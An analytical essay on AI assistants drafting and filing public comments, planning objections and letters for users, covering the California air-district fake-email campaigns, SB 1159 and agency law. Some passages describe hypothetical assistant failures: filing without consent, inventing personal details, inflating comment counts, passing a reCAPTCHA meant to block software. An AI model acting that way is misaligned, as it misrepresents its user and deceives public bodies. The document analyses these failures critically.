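# How an AI Agent Should Behave When Speaking for Its User in Civic Processes

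## What it means for an assistant to speak for its user

An AI assistant speaks for its user when it drafts or sends something in the user's name. In a civic process, the recipient is a public body and the aim is to influence a decision. The text may be a comment on a proposed regulation, a letter to a legislator, an objection to a building scheme, testimony at a hearing or a contribution to a public deliberation. The term "civic submission" covers all of these.

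Chatbots have written submissions to public bodies for several years, but filing them is newer. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) noted in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that the leading AI companies had all released, or were developing, agents that operate a web browser on a user's behalf, with varying success. Many public bodies take submissions through a web form or by email, so such an agent can in principle handle the whole process, from reading the proposal to sending the response.

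### What each process does with one person's input

The best documented process is American rulemaking. A federal agency that wants to issue a regulation publishes a proposal, and anyone may send in "data, views, or arguments" before the agency writes the final version. According to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, the agency must consider the relevant matter in the comments, and courts have required agencies to show that they answered any comment raising a significant issue. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (2026), by Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who read and answered public comments, points out that the law does not require agencies to weigh the number of comments. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, states that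 "The comment process is not a vote." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells commenters that much of the public mistakes a form letter for a vote.

A sentence that an assistant writes in a public comment can end up in binding law, which is a reason to care whether the user means it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years and used language models to match them with the text of final rules. Agencies had directly adopted the commenter's wording in 26% of cases where a comment matched a provision they had added, and in about 11% of cases where it matched a provision they had modified. These percentages cover only matched comments, and most comments did not match any provision.

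Comment counts do have an effect outside the law, through the press. Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file on Regulations.gov could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that figure to the public count. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on one proposal about federal grants when the true figure was a little over 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026).

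A legislator's office has no comparable duty to answer arguments. In the US Congress, staff check that the writer lives in the district, log the message, group it with similar ones and send a reply, and in 92% of offices someone then compiles a "mail report" for colleagues, according to the guide *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*. These offices record some opinions, but often they count only how many people wrote about a topic. The political scientist Claire Abernathy surveyed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014 for *Managing constituent correspondence*. Some 95% logged every letter and email and 89% tagged the issue, but only 65% noted which side the writer took, and only nine offices said their mail reports gave the split for and against. About half listed only the issues that drew the most mail. The survey is old, but the software may not have changed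 much since. At a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the subcommittee's chair said the House had relied for decades on a few correspondence systems that were not cutting edge.

Which of an assistant's mistakes do the most harm depends on the civic process. A congressional office may keep only the topic, the address and perhaps the side taken from a letter, so getting the side wrong ruins it. In a rulemaking comment, the reasons matter most, and a wrong reason does damage even when the overall position is right.

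Planning objections resemble rulemaking comments, but they concern whether a local authority should allow a particular scheme. In Britain, the authority is supposed to weigh objections by their planning grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, rather than by their number. Requests for public records are a marginal case because they seek documents, and the requester's opinions normally play no part. A ballot records a choice without reasons, and election law generally allows only the voter or a human proxy appointed by the voter to cast it.

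Participants have to do the most in organised deliberations. Lazar and Cuéllar describe the procedure of a 2024 experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group can agree on. Participants in small groups wrote their opinions, and the system generated candidate group statements. Participants ranked the candidates, criticised the winner, ranked a set of revisions and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one. A round took about 15 minutes. Anyone standing in for a participant would have had to respond several times to text that did not exist when the round began. Participants do less in looser consultations. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies lets citizens comment on draft laws and uses software to cluster similar arguments for legislators, as Wilson (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told Congress on behalf of the POPVOX Foundation,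 a nonprofit that advises legislatures on technology. One person's comment there mostly counts as part of a cluster.

### How much the user hands over

Users can give an assistant more or less of the work. Five steps cover most of the range:

1. The assistant corrects a text that the user wrote.
2. The assistant drafts from the user's instructions, and the user edits and files the draft.
3. The assistant drafts and also files, once the user has approved the final text.
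4. The assistant files first and notifies the user afterwards.
5. The user grants a standing delegation: permission to make submissions over time without approving each one.

Standing delegation already exists in a crude form. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that lets a citizen register an objection, for example to housing projects, and then automatically sends it to every project under review.

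The biggest change is from approving a text before the assistant submits it to hearing about it afterward, because the user can then no longer stop a mistake from reaching the public body. Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish task-autonomy, the ability to complete a task without oversight, from role-autonomy, which includes choosing the tasks. An assistant needs only task-autonomy to file one comment and report back. Under standing delegation, it also has some role-autonomy, because it watches for new proposals and decides which ones its user would care about. It can therefore misjudge the user's interests when choosing a proposal, before it starts writing.

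### Fidelity, consent and disclosure

An assistant that speaks for someone has three obligations, and it can break any one of them while keeping the others.

Fidelity is how closely a submission matches what the user would say, in position, reasons and strength of feeling. Suppose a user tells her assistant that she could accept a ban on new gas heaters if it came with a subsidy. The assistant breaches fidelity if it writes a comment demanding that the agency drop the ban. It also breaches fidelity if it states her position correctly but invents a story about her son's asthma.

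Consent is the user's permission for the submission to go out under their name. An assistant with access to a user's email violates that consent if it sends the council an objection the user never asked for. Filing under someone's name without their authorisation is false attribution. Some Californians have said this happened to them when air-quality regulators received comments in their names. Agency law has its own test of permission, called actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably understands the user to have allowed.

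Disclosure means telling the people concerned what part the assistant played. The public body may need to know that software wrote or sent the text, and the user needs to know what was sent and which parts of it the assistant supplied. Disclosure fails, for example, if a planning officer receives forty differently worded letters from one street and believes that forty people each wrote their own, because nobody told her that one program wrote them all.

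How much help calls for disclosure is less clear, because official definitions differ. The Administrative Conference defines computer-generated comments as those whose "substantive content" comes from software rather than humans. Richard Revesz, who headed the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, used the term for comments that a computer tool generates "in part or in full". If a user dictates her reasons and the assistant writes them up, the comment is computer-generated by Revesz's definition but arguably not by the Conference's.

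To speak for a user, an assistant needs both the user's permission and an accurate account of the user's views. Suppose an assistant knows from months of conversation that its user opposes a bypass, and it files an objection that matches his views without asking him. He may have wanted to keep quiet because his employer is bidding for the contract or his neighbour is selling the land, and now his name is in a public file. Another user might approve a four-page comment after reading only the first page, missing that page three endorses an exemption she would have fought. The agency then has a false account of her opinion, even though she gave permission. A note saying that AI helped write the comment would not fix either problem.

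### Gaps

Most failures of fidelity probably begin with a gap, meaning a point that the submission must address but on which the user has given the assistant no view. Such gaps are normal. Spangher and colleagues selected 558 proposed rules for their benchmark of model-written comments, and these contained 22,837 provisions, or about 41 per rule. Hardly any member of the public has a view on 41 provisions. Human commenters together addressed 46% of the provisions in a typical rule, while the language models tested addressed between 78% and 99%. Following official advice to commenters can also create gaps. The *Commenter's Checklist* recommends supporting claims with reasoning and evidence and addressing trade-offs and opposing views, but a user who has said only "I'm against this" has supplied none of that.

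When the assistant does not know the user's view on a point, it can infer a view and write it in, ask the user, or decline, either by leaving the point out or by not making the submission at all. Asking takes some of the time the user hoped to save. Leaving the point out may produce a thin comment that an agency can easily dismiss. Inferring a view is quick and produces the most complete text, but it risks putting the user on record with an opinion she does not hold.

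An assistant has some basis for inferring what its user would choose. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on the choices of Brazilian volunteers who had picked between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted each person's choices on pairs held back from training more accurately than a rule that assumed everyone backs the proposals of the candidate on their own side. That rule is a modest baseline, and the result leaves open whether the volunteers would have allowed even a correct prediction to be submitted in their names.

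When an assistant fills a gap, what it should write depends on whether it represents its user as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate says what the represented person would say, while a trustee says what he or she judges best for that person.

### The case for assisted participation, and the case against

Taking part in public decisions takes time, and some people have less of it than others. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that online commenting had opened the process to people who have caring responsibilities, work shifts, or have mobility problems or disabilities. Hickler was talking about web forms, but an assistant that cuts the work further should help the same people. Wilson argues that chatbots are available at all hours, whatever a person's age, language or education, and that they offer a way to take part to someone intimidated by the thought of telephoning a representative.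 Revesz gave the example of a newcomer to the regulatory process who uses AI to draft a comment.

Expertise may be the strongest reason for an assistant to speak for its user. Agencies must justify their rules in legal and economic terms, and Spangher and colleagues found that 67% of law firms' comments concentrated on legal questions and 63% of industry's on economic ones. Individuals' comments were spread across many concerns, and fewer than one in ten was technical. An assistant could put a resident's complaint into a form that an agency has to answer.

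One argument against this is the volume of comments. Comments published on Regulations.gov averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, by Marcum and Paine's count. The rise began long before chatbots could write a passable comment, and it comes mainly from a few proposals that attract very large organised campaigns. Agencies have coped partly by using software that groups repeated text; Revesz mentions a case where this reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. An assistant that words every comment differently makes that grouping harder. Comments that take little effort to write are also weaker evidence of how much people care. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that the system relies on "some friction, some effort", and that if AI removes the effort, an official can no longer tell what matters to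 the public.

Another worry is that agents will make different users' comments sound alike. When Spangher and colleagues had five language models comment on the 558 rules, outright opposition made up 5.1% of the models' claims, compared with 30.4% of people's. Arguments from personal experience fell from 5.8% among people to 0.8% in GPT-5-mini's output. Most of the models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions, and prompting them to argue like labour advocates did not eliminate the difference. The models were given no particular user's views, so these figures describe the model default, the position a model takes when it is told nothing about the user. They do not measure how faithfully a model follows a user's instructions. But when those instructions leave a gap, the agent is likely to fill it from the default. The newest model tested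 was GPT-5, from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

Delegating to an assistant may also reduce how much users think for themselves. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that participation has value beyond its effect on the decision, because people learn from taking part and work out which goals they hold, and because intermediaries can dilute what individuals are trying to achieve. They also think that democracy needs delegation, and that citizens can reasonably want different amounts of participation and delegation. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, but if it is right, users should lose more of the value of participation with each step of delegation. A user who dictates her reasons to an assistant still has to have some. If she instead set up an automatic objector last year, she may not know what it objected to on her behalf this morning.

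## False comments to California's air regulators and the law that followed

Public comments were filed in the names of people who never agreed to them well before language models could write a passable letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and received more than 22 million. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had filed 7.7 million, and half a million came from Russian email addresses. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, repeats the figure for Russian addresses.

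Lead-generation firms produced much of the rest. These firms collect people's contact details online, often by offering gift cards or prize draws, and sell them to marketers. Broadband companies funded a campaign to repeal the rules, and James attributed more than 8.5 million fake comments to it. The firms were supposed to recruit supporters but filed comments under the names of millions of real people who had not consented, and James fined them. A language model could have made the fakes harder to detect by wording each one differently. According to a Brennan Center analysis quoted in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), regulators caught one batch of more than a million comments only because hundreds of thousands were so alike.

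### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 to reject two rules that staff had spent nearly two years preparing. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas furnace and water heater they sold, and set targets for electric models to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Gas heaters would have stayed on sale. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most of its agenda items draw fewer than ten comments.

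Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the emails. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink had hired CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times published an investigation in February 2026, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had told a trade magazine that the company approached more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. Takemura reports in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Klink said in the same magazine that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach.

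Staff at the district had been suspicious for some time. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. The district's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 people whose names were on comments and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the comments.

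Three of the five people who answered denied sending the emails, but that 60% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the 20,000 emails that were falsely attributed. Even a random sample of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%, and this sample was not random, because the five chose to answer. People who learn that their names were used without their knowledge have more reason to reply than people who sent the emails themselves, which would raise the share of denials. A forger may also have paired real names with dead email addresses, which would lower it, because nobody at a dead address can reply. Without some assumption about the 167 people who did not answer, the share of false attributions among the 172 could be anything from under 2%, if the three were the only ones, to almost 99%, if only the two who confirmed had taken part.

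The agency told reporters that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four people on the list, and according to QOSHE, all four said they had sent nothing. The Sierra Club had supported the rules, and four people are again too few to estimate what share of the comments were false. But their replies do establish that some people denied authorising comments in their names, which is enough to justify an investigation.

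A denial can also be an honest mistake. CiviClick says its platform asks people questions about an issue, such as how a tax rise would affect their budget, and uses the answers to tailor an email. Someone who answered a few questions on a phone in April may not recognise the resulting letter in June. She gave some form of consent, but perhaps not to that text. A dated record that each person saw and approved the final wording would settle most of these disputes, and an assistant that files for its user can easily keep one.

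CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, but confirms that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of that denial. According to Planning Magazine, the district examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them. So the best-known American case of AI-written comments may not have involved AI. Many accounts, including some by legislators, omit this.

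The emails' effect on the board is also uncertain. Unnamed insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the volume of emails almost certainly influenced the decision. But Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people attended the meeting, in person or online, to speak on both sides.

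### The Bay Area emails, and the calls for an investigation

A similar complaint arose in the Bay Area. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by a business association called the Bay Area Council, emailed board members of the region's air district while they were considering pollution rules. It used Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features. According to Sierra Club (2026), the emails went straight to board members, where the public could not see them. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten had been sent without the consent of the people named. Anthony Clewis of San Pablo told the paper he never wrote the letter attributed to him.

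This is firmer evidence of false attribution than the South Coast sample, since ten people out of a known set of 85 disowned the emails sent in their names. Ten is still only a minimum, and it is unclear whether the 85 are typical of the whole campaign. Private delivery also makes false comments harder for the people named to discover. A resident can search a public docket for her own name, but without the records request Clewis would probably never have learned that an opinion had been submitted under his.

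Two county commissioners in North Carolina had a simpler way to check. They replied to constituents who had apparently emailed them through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and the constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Replying personally is quite a good way for elected officials to detect false attribution, at least when there are few messages.

In February 2026, advocates asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). In March, 22 state and local officials sent Bonta and four district attorneys a letter about both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). "Astroturf" means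 a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in mid-March, and nobody appears to have announced an investigation or a charge since. The public still doesn't know who paid for the South Coast campaign.

### SB 1159, clause by clause

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows no votes against the bill in any committee or on either floor. The governor signed it on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the final text, notes that most California bills take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so the act should apply from the start of 2027.

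The act amends seven California laws that cover public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. In these laws, "person" and similar terms for those who may engage with an agency no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. The terms still include corporations and associations. In its findings, the legislature explains that these laws presuppose participants with consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment and membership in the political community.

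This clause means that an agency does not have to answer a records request or consider a comment from software acting on its own behalf. The practical effect is hard to see. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) acknowledges that no agency had thought it had to, and adds that it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". Almost every submission that software makes has a person or company behind it, and the hard question is when the submission counts as theirs.

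California's rulemaking law lets an interested person, or a "duly authorized representative", submit written arguments. A lawyer or a neighbour can be that representative, but after SB 1159 an AI assistant probably cannot, because a representative is also someone who engages with the rulemaking agency. On that reading, a comment that an assistant files must be the user's own, made with a tool. The law of agency determines whether her instructions were enough to make it hers.

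The act does not prohibit a natural person from using AI, autonomous agents or robots to "facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency. It specifically mentions assistive technology for people with disabilities. However, the volume and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

This clause matters most to an assistant, and it is loosely drafted. The act gives no number and does not define "ordinary". The clause protects only natural persons, so a small charity that uses AI to draft its comments has no express protection, although it is still a "person" under these laws. The act also specifies no consequence for going over the limit. The definitional sections prohibit nothing themselves, so a user who files too often has not obviously broken any rule. An agency could presumably treat the excess filings as coming from a machine and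 ignore them.

Section 8319 of the Government Code separately forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. This ban is wider than the rest of the act because it covers dealings with government agencies generally, not only those under the seven laws. The section states no penalty and does not specify who can enforce it.

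Section 8319 applies only to those who act "knowingly" and use AI. The first requirement would protect a company that honestly believed its contractor had obtained consent, which is roughly what a client of a lead-generation firm would argue. Under the second, using a mail-merge program to copy names from a marketing list into a form letter is outside the section, though it is false attribution by any ordinary standard. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI for the South Coast campaign, the ban would not have covered the incident that prompted it, even if all 20,000 people had been impersonated.

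**Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool"** that meets the standards of another California law, the AI Transparency Act. That law makes the developers of large AI systems provide a free tool for checking whether their own systems produced a piece of content. The Assembly committee describes these tools as covering audio, images and video, which leaves out text. They might help a clerk who suspects that a speaker on a video call is synthetic, a concern Cabaldon raised, but they will not help with written letters. In *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, a commentary in favour of the bill, Weinberg (2026) concedes that agencies will find it hard to verify at scale which comments are human. Weinberg thinks the bill's statement of principle matters anyway, because participation that an interest group can automate for nothing "has effectively been abolished".

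### Four situations

Suppose that a city proposes to close a branch library and a resident opposes the closure.

She asks her assistant for a letter, changes a paragraph and sends it. The act clearly allows this, because she is speaking for herself and one letter is an ordinary number to send.

The answer should be the same if the assistant also fills in the city's web form once she has approved the text. The act lists autonomous agents among the things a person may use, and a form completed at her instruction truthfully represents that she submitted something. This depends on her approval, but the submission would still be lawful under SB 1159 if she had skimmed the text and missed a sentence she disagreed with. An assistant can therefore comply with the act and still get her views wrong.

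Now suppose that she has told the assistant to watch the city's agendas and object to cuts in public services, and it files something every week without showing her. The frequency alone may not be a problem. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, reminded legislators that city clerks have always had regulars who want to speak on every item. Weekly filings to forty councils would look much less like ordinary participation. It is harder to say whether the filings are "the person's own engagement" when she does not know what they contain or that the proposal exists. The legislature complained in its findings of interactions that "simulate human participation but lack genuine human deliberation or judgment", and a court could use that phrase against her. It could also hold that she deliberated when she wrote the instruction. Until a court rules, it is safer for the assistant to show her each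 submission before filing it. Whether she could cure the defect by approving the objections afterwards is a question of ratification under agency law.

The limit on volume also applies to each person separately. If ten thousand residents each give the same assistant the same standing instruction, each of them may stay within ordinary participation while the council receives ten thousand objections a week. The legislature's main stated fear was that automated comments would overwhelm agencies, and the act does little to prevent that from happening in this way.

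Finally, suppose the assistant tries to improve her letter by inventing a daughter who learned to read at the branch. Section 8319 does not seem to cover this, because it forbids falsely claiming that a person took part, and she did take part. It would cover a second letter filed in the name of an invented neighbour, since no such person engaged with the city. The act therefore deals with consent and barely addresses whether a comment represents the person accurately. Other laws on false statements to officials might apply to the invented daughter, but SB 1159 adds nothing to them, so an assistant needs its own rule against making up facts about a user's life.

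Objector, a British service that Cabaldon cited as a warning, falls between these situations. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. According to a Guardian article that the Assembly committee quotes, the service scans a planning application for grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It then writes objection letters and speeches to the planning committee, and can make videos to influence councillors. The British service that Planning Magazine describes is more automatic, but it may be the same product.

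A Californian who used something like Objector once, on one building, would be complying with the act. Yet the service supplies nearly all the reasons. Its user may arrive with only a dislike of the scheme and leave with a letter about drainage and parking. Turning a complaint into grounds that count is useful, and human planning consultants sell the same service. But the letter would misrepresent the user if it said she was worried about drainage when she was not. She can fix that by striking out the grounds she does not hold, provided the assistant shows her which ones it found by itself.

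### Whether the user must disclose AI help

SB 1159 does not require users to disclose that AI helped with a comment. Leaving out a drafting tool is different from falsely claiming that a person took part. An agency could perhaps ask about AI use on its form, and a false answer would then raise separate problems.

California has had a bot disclosure law since 2019, but it was written for elections and sales. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, for the purpose of deceiving them about the content to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable, according to CalMatters' summary in *AB 410* (2025). A "bot" is an online account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person.

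Hardly any civic submission by an assistant would meet that test. A vote of an air district's board is not a vote in an election. An email that a user approves is arguably the result of a person, even when software wrote and sent it. The law also requires an intent to deceive about content, so it would not cover an assistant that conveyed its user's real views without mentioning itself. Standing delegation comes closest to the definition of a bot, because an account that files every week without anyone reviewing the filings is substantially automated, but its purpose would still not be one the law covers.

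A broader bill, AB 410, would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot before interacting with a person autonomously, and to answer truthfully if asked what it was. That might have covered an assistant that telephones a planning office or exchanges emails with a clerk. A legislative committee held the bill back in August 2025. California now has a ban on inventing participants and a narrow rule about bots in elections and commerce, but neither requires anyone to tell a planning officer that forty letters from one street came from the same program.

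A general duty to label AI help would have its own drawbacks. SB 1159's definition of artificial intelligence covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output, so even a grammar checker might count. Officials might also discount labelled comments, which would penalize the people who most need help with writing for being honest. The case for disclosure is stronger when an assistant has chosen the arguments or filed the comment without review, because the agency would read the comment differently if it knew.

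### The objections, and what the amendments changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) shows that when the committee considered the bill in March 2026, the text contained only findings and a provision excluding AI from the meaning of "person". Local governments, environmental groups and nonprofits supported the bill. Oakland Privacy opposed it soon afterwards, and the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government and free speech, had joined the opposition by June.

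Their main argument was that if an agency may disregard comments from AI, an official has to judge whether each comment came from a person, and the bill offered no criteria for this. Oakland Privacy noted that bulk emails can be legitimate, since advocacy groups have organised them for years, and that an official could hardly separate real comments from fraudulent ones without intruding on people's privacy. California's law on local meetings lets people comment without giving a name or address, and they may use an alias. A check strict enough to catch false attribution could end that anonymity. The group also feared that officials would respond to unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI".

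The First Amendment Coalition was concerned about public records requests. A reporter or researcher who wants to know how many California cities do a certain thing has to ask every city, and may reasonably use AI to write and send the requests. An agency that didn't want to answer could declare the requester to be a machine. Both groups also called the bill unnecessary, because the records law already lets agencies push back against requests that are too broad or burdensome, and because bulk email and fraud existed before AI.

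The Assembly's privacy committee addressed some of these concerns on 23 June. Its amendments added the clause protecting people who use AI for their own engagement and the ban on falsely representing that a person took part. They also replaced "detection tool" with "disclosure verification tool", to match changes in the AI Transparency Act. The clause deals with much of the fear that the law would deter people from using a drafting tool, and the ban targets the fraud that the original bill barely covered.

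The amendments did not settle who decides whether a comment came from a machine. The final act has no criteria for that finding, and no appeal for a resident whose comment an official rejects on that ground. The limit on volume may strengthen the Coalition's objection, because a researcher who sends the same request to 480 cities is doing useful work at a volume that few people would call ordinary. The opponents' claim that existing tools were enough is weaker, at least for comments. An agency can ask a requester to narrow a request for records, but that power doesn't help a board find out whether 20,000 people exist and meant what their emails said.

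Supporters also overstated the evidence. Cabaldon told the Senate's privacy committee that the South Coast district had received more than 20,000 "AI-generated" comments, and Weinberg's commentary describes them the same way, but the district had not concluded that AI generated them. A ban on false attribution can be justified without that claim, because the three people who disowned their letters would have the same grievance whether AI or a person wrote them.

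### Federal practice

O'Reilly points out that federal agencies have no general duty to check who sends them comments. In 2024, the House passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have required verification that a real person was behind each electronic comment, but it did not become law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024), legislation proposed that year also called for White House guidance on using software to identify mass campaigns and computer-generated comments, and for a report by Congress's audit office on how common computer-generated comments are.

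Agencies instead have advice from the Administrative Conference, whose 2021 recommendation treats mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments as separate problems. For mass comments, it encourages agencies to use software that groups duplicates, so that they can post one example with a count. For false attribution, it recommends that agencies let people report comments filed in their names, even after the deadline, and ask to have them removed or made anonymous. Under the recommendation, an agency that relies on a comment it knows is falsely attributed should keep an anonymous version in the public file. Agencies have to answer arguments, and may want to keep a sound one without the stolen name, whoever sent it. The Conference returned to the subject in 2026 with a request for public comments.

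That remedy works only if victims come across their own names in a docket, and few would think to look there. An assistant can avoid the problem more easily by giving its user a copy of whatever it files and the reference number the agency returns.

In November 2024, Regulations.gov was using reCAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to show they are not robots, to check submissions, and officials were working on further checks, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). The same document acknowledges that AI drafting might help commenters, but the test is designed to stop software from submitting comments. An assistant that meets such a test should hand the last step back to its user, even if it could pass. This takes a few seconds and means that a person is present when the comment is filed, which is the purpose of the test.

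A reCAPTCHA test can show at most that a human was present, not that the human is the person named on the form or that only one human is involved. The site also used to let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, so a user could inflate the count without inventing names. Marcum and Haddad tested that field on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the public count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which operates the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and later reworded the description of the count.

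Others may have used the field before them. Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. For most rules, the two numbers were close. But a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft, which would usually draw a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and four posted, and a rule about how to pay copyright royalties showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated these figures, but they could think of no other explanation. A large gap can also have a legitimate cause. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one representative letter for each mass campaign, which is probably why its recent rule on protected waters showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted.

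The agency that fixed the form did not correct the old totals. The Bureau of Land Management proposal still shows 1,037,743 submissions, nearly all of them from one test. Other public bodies may still have forms with a similar field, and an assistant filing for a single user should enter 1 there. If it enters a higher number, it claims to speak for people who have never heard of the filing.

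## What the law of agency would require of an assistant

SB 1159 protects a person's "own engagement" with a public body, but it does not specify when something an assistant files is the user's own. Courts have long dealt with a similar question about brokers, lawyers and employees, who act in someone else's name, and the rules they developed are the common law of agency. American courts often rely on the summary of these rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to another, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees.

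An AI assistant is not an agent under the Restatement. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes an official note to it that computer programs are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, likewise excludes machines and computer programs. In law, then, an assistant is more like a tool than an agent, and any legal duty falls on the user or on the company that provides the assistant. But developers can build assistants to behave as a good agent would. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law this way, to specify goals to meet and harms to avoid.

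### Giving authority, and proving it

Suppose a federal fisheries agency proposes to end the salmon season two weeks early, lower the daily catch limit, and raise permit fees. A woman who runs a fishing charter boat tells her assistant, "File a comment saying I'm against this. I'd lose my late-August bookings." She doesn't mention the catch limit or the fees.

A human agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act. The boat owner's request would give her that authority to file a comment against the early closure, but months of complaining about the agency would not, because complaining is not a request to file anything.

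An agent has apparent authority only if the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal, according to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), part of an online law textbook. An agent therefore cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it. The Californians who disowned the emails sent in their names had given the air regulators no reason to think that anyone spoke for them.

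Apparent authority can be wider than the user's actual instructions. If the boat owner tells the fisheries agency that her assistant will handle her correspondence, but privately tells the assistant to concede nothing, an official who hasn't seen the second message may reasonably rely on the first. A public comment rarely commits its author to anything, so the difference matters more when a participant can give something up, for example by withdrawing a planning objection.

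Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, ran into the problem of proof when it built a feedback agent with the software company Genesys. Consumer Reports' *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* gives the example of a shopper who says, "Tell AcmeShop their packaging was hard to recycle." The agent asks for any missing details, converts the complaint into the fields the shop's system expects, and delivers it. But the prototype does not link the feedback to a customer account, so the shop cannot tell whether a real customer authorised it. Consumer Reports plans to add identity next, but even a verified name would not show a public body what the user had agreed to, so an assistant would also need its dated record of the user's approval.

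Authority can also end, which matters most for standing delegation. A principal can normally revoke it at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. Under the Restatement, authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. A user might tell her assistant in January to oppose every new block of flats in town, then mention in June that her daughter can't find anywhere to live there. A careful agent would stop and ask whether she still wants it to object. A principal's death ends an agent's authority only when the agent learns of it, so under the same rule an assistant could keep objecting on a dead user's behalf until it learned of the death.

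### When the instructions are silent

Principals do not spell out every step an agent may take. Open Casebook quotes the Restatement's rule that actual authority extends to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. In its example, a mechanic asked to fix a car's brakes does not need separate permission to use a particular socket, but would not be authorised to set up a research laboratory for new braking technology.

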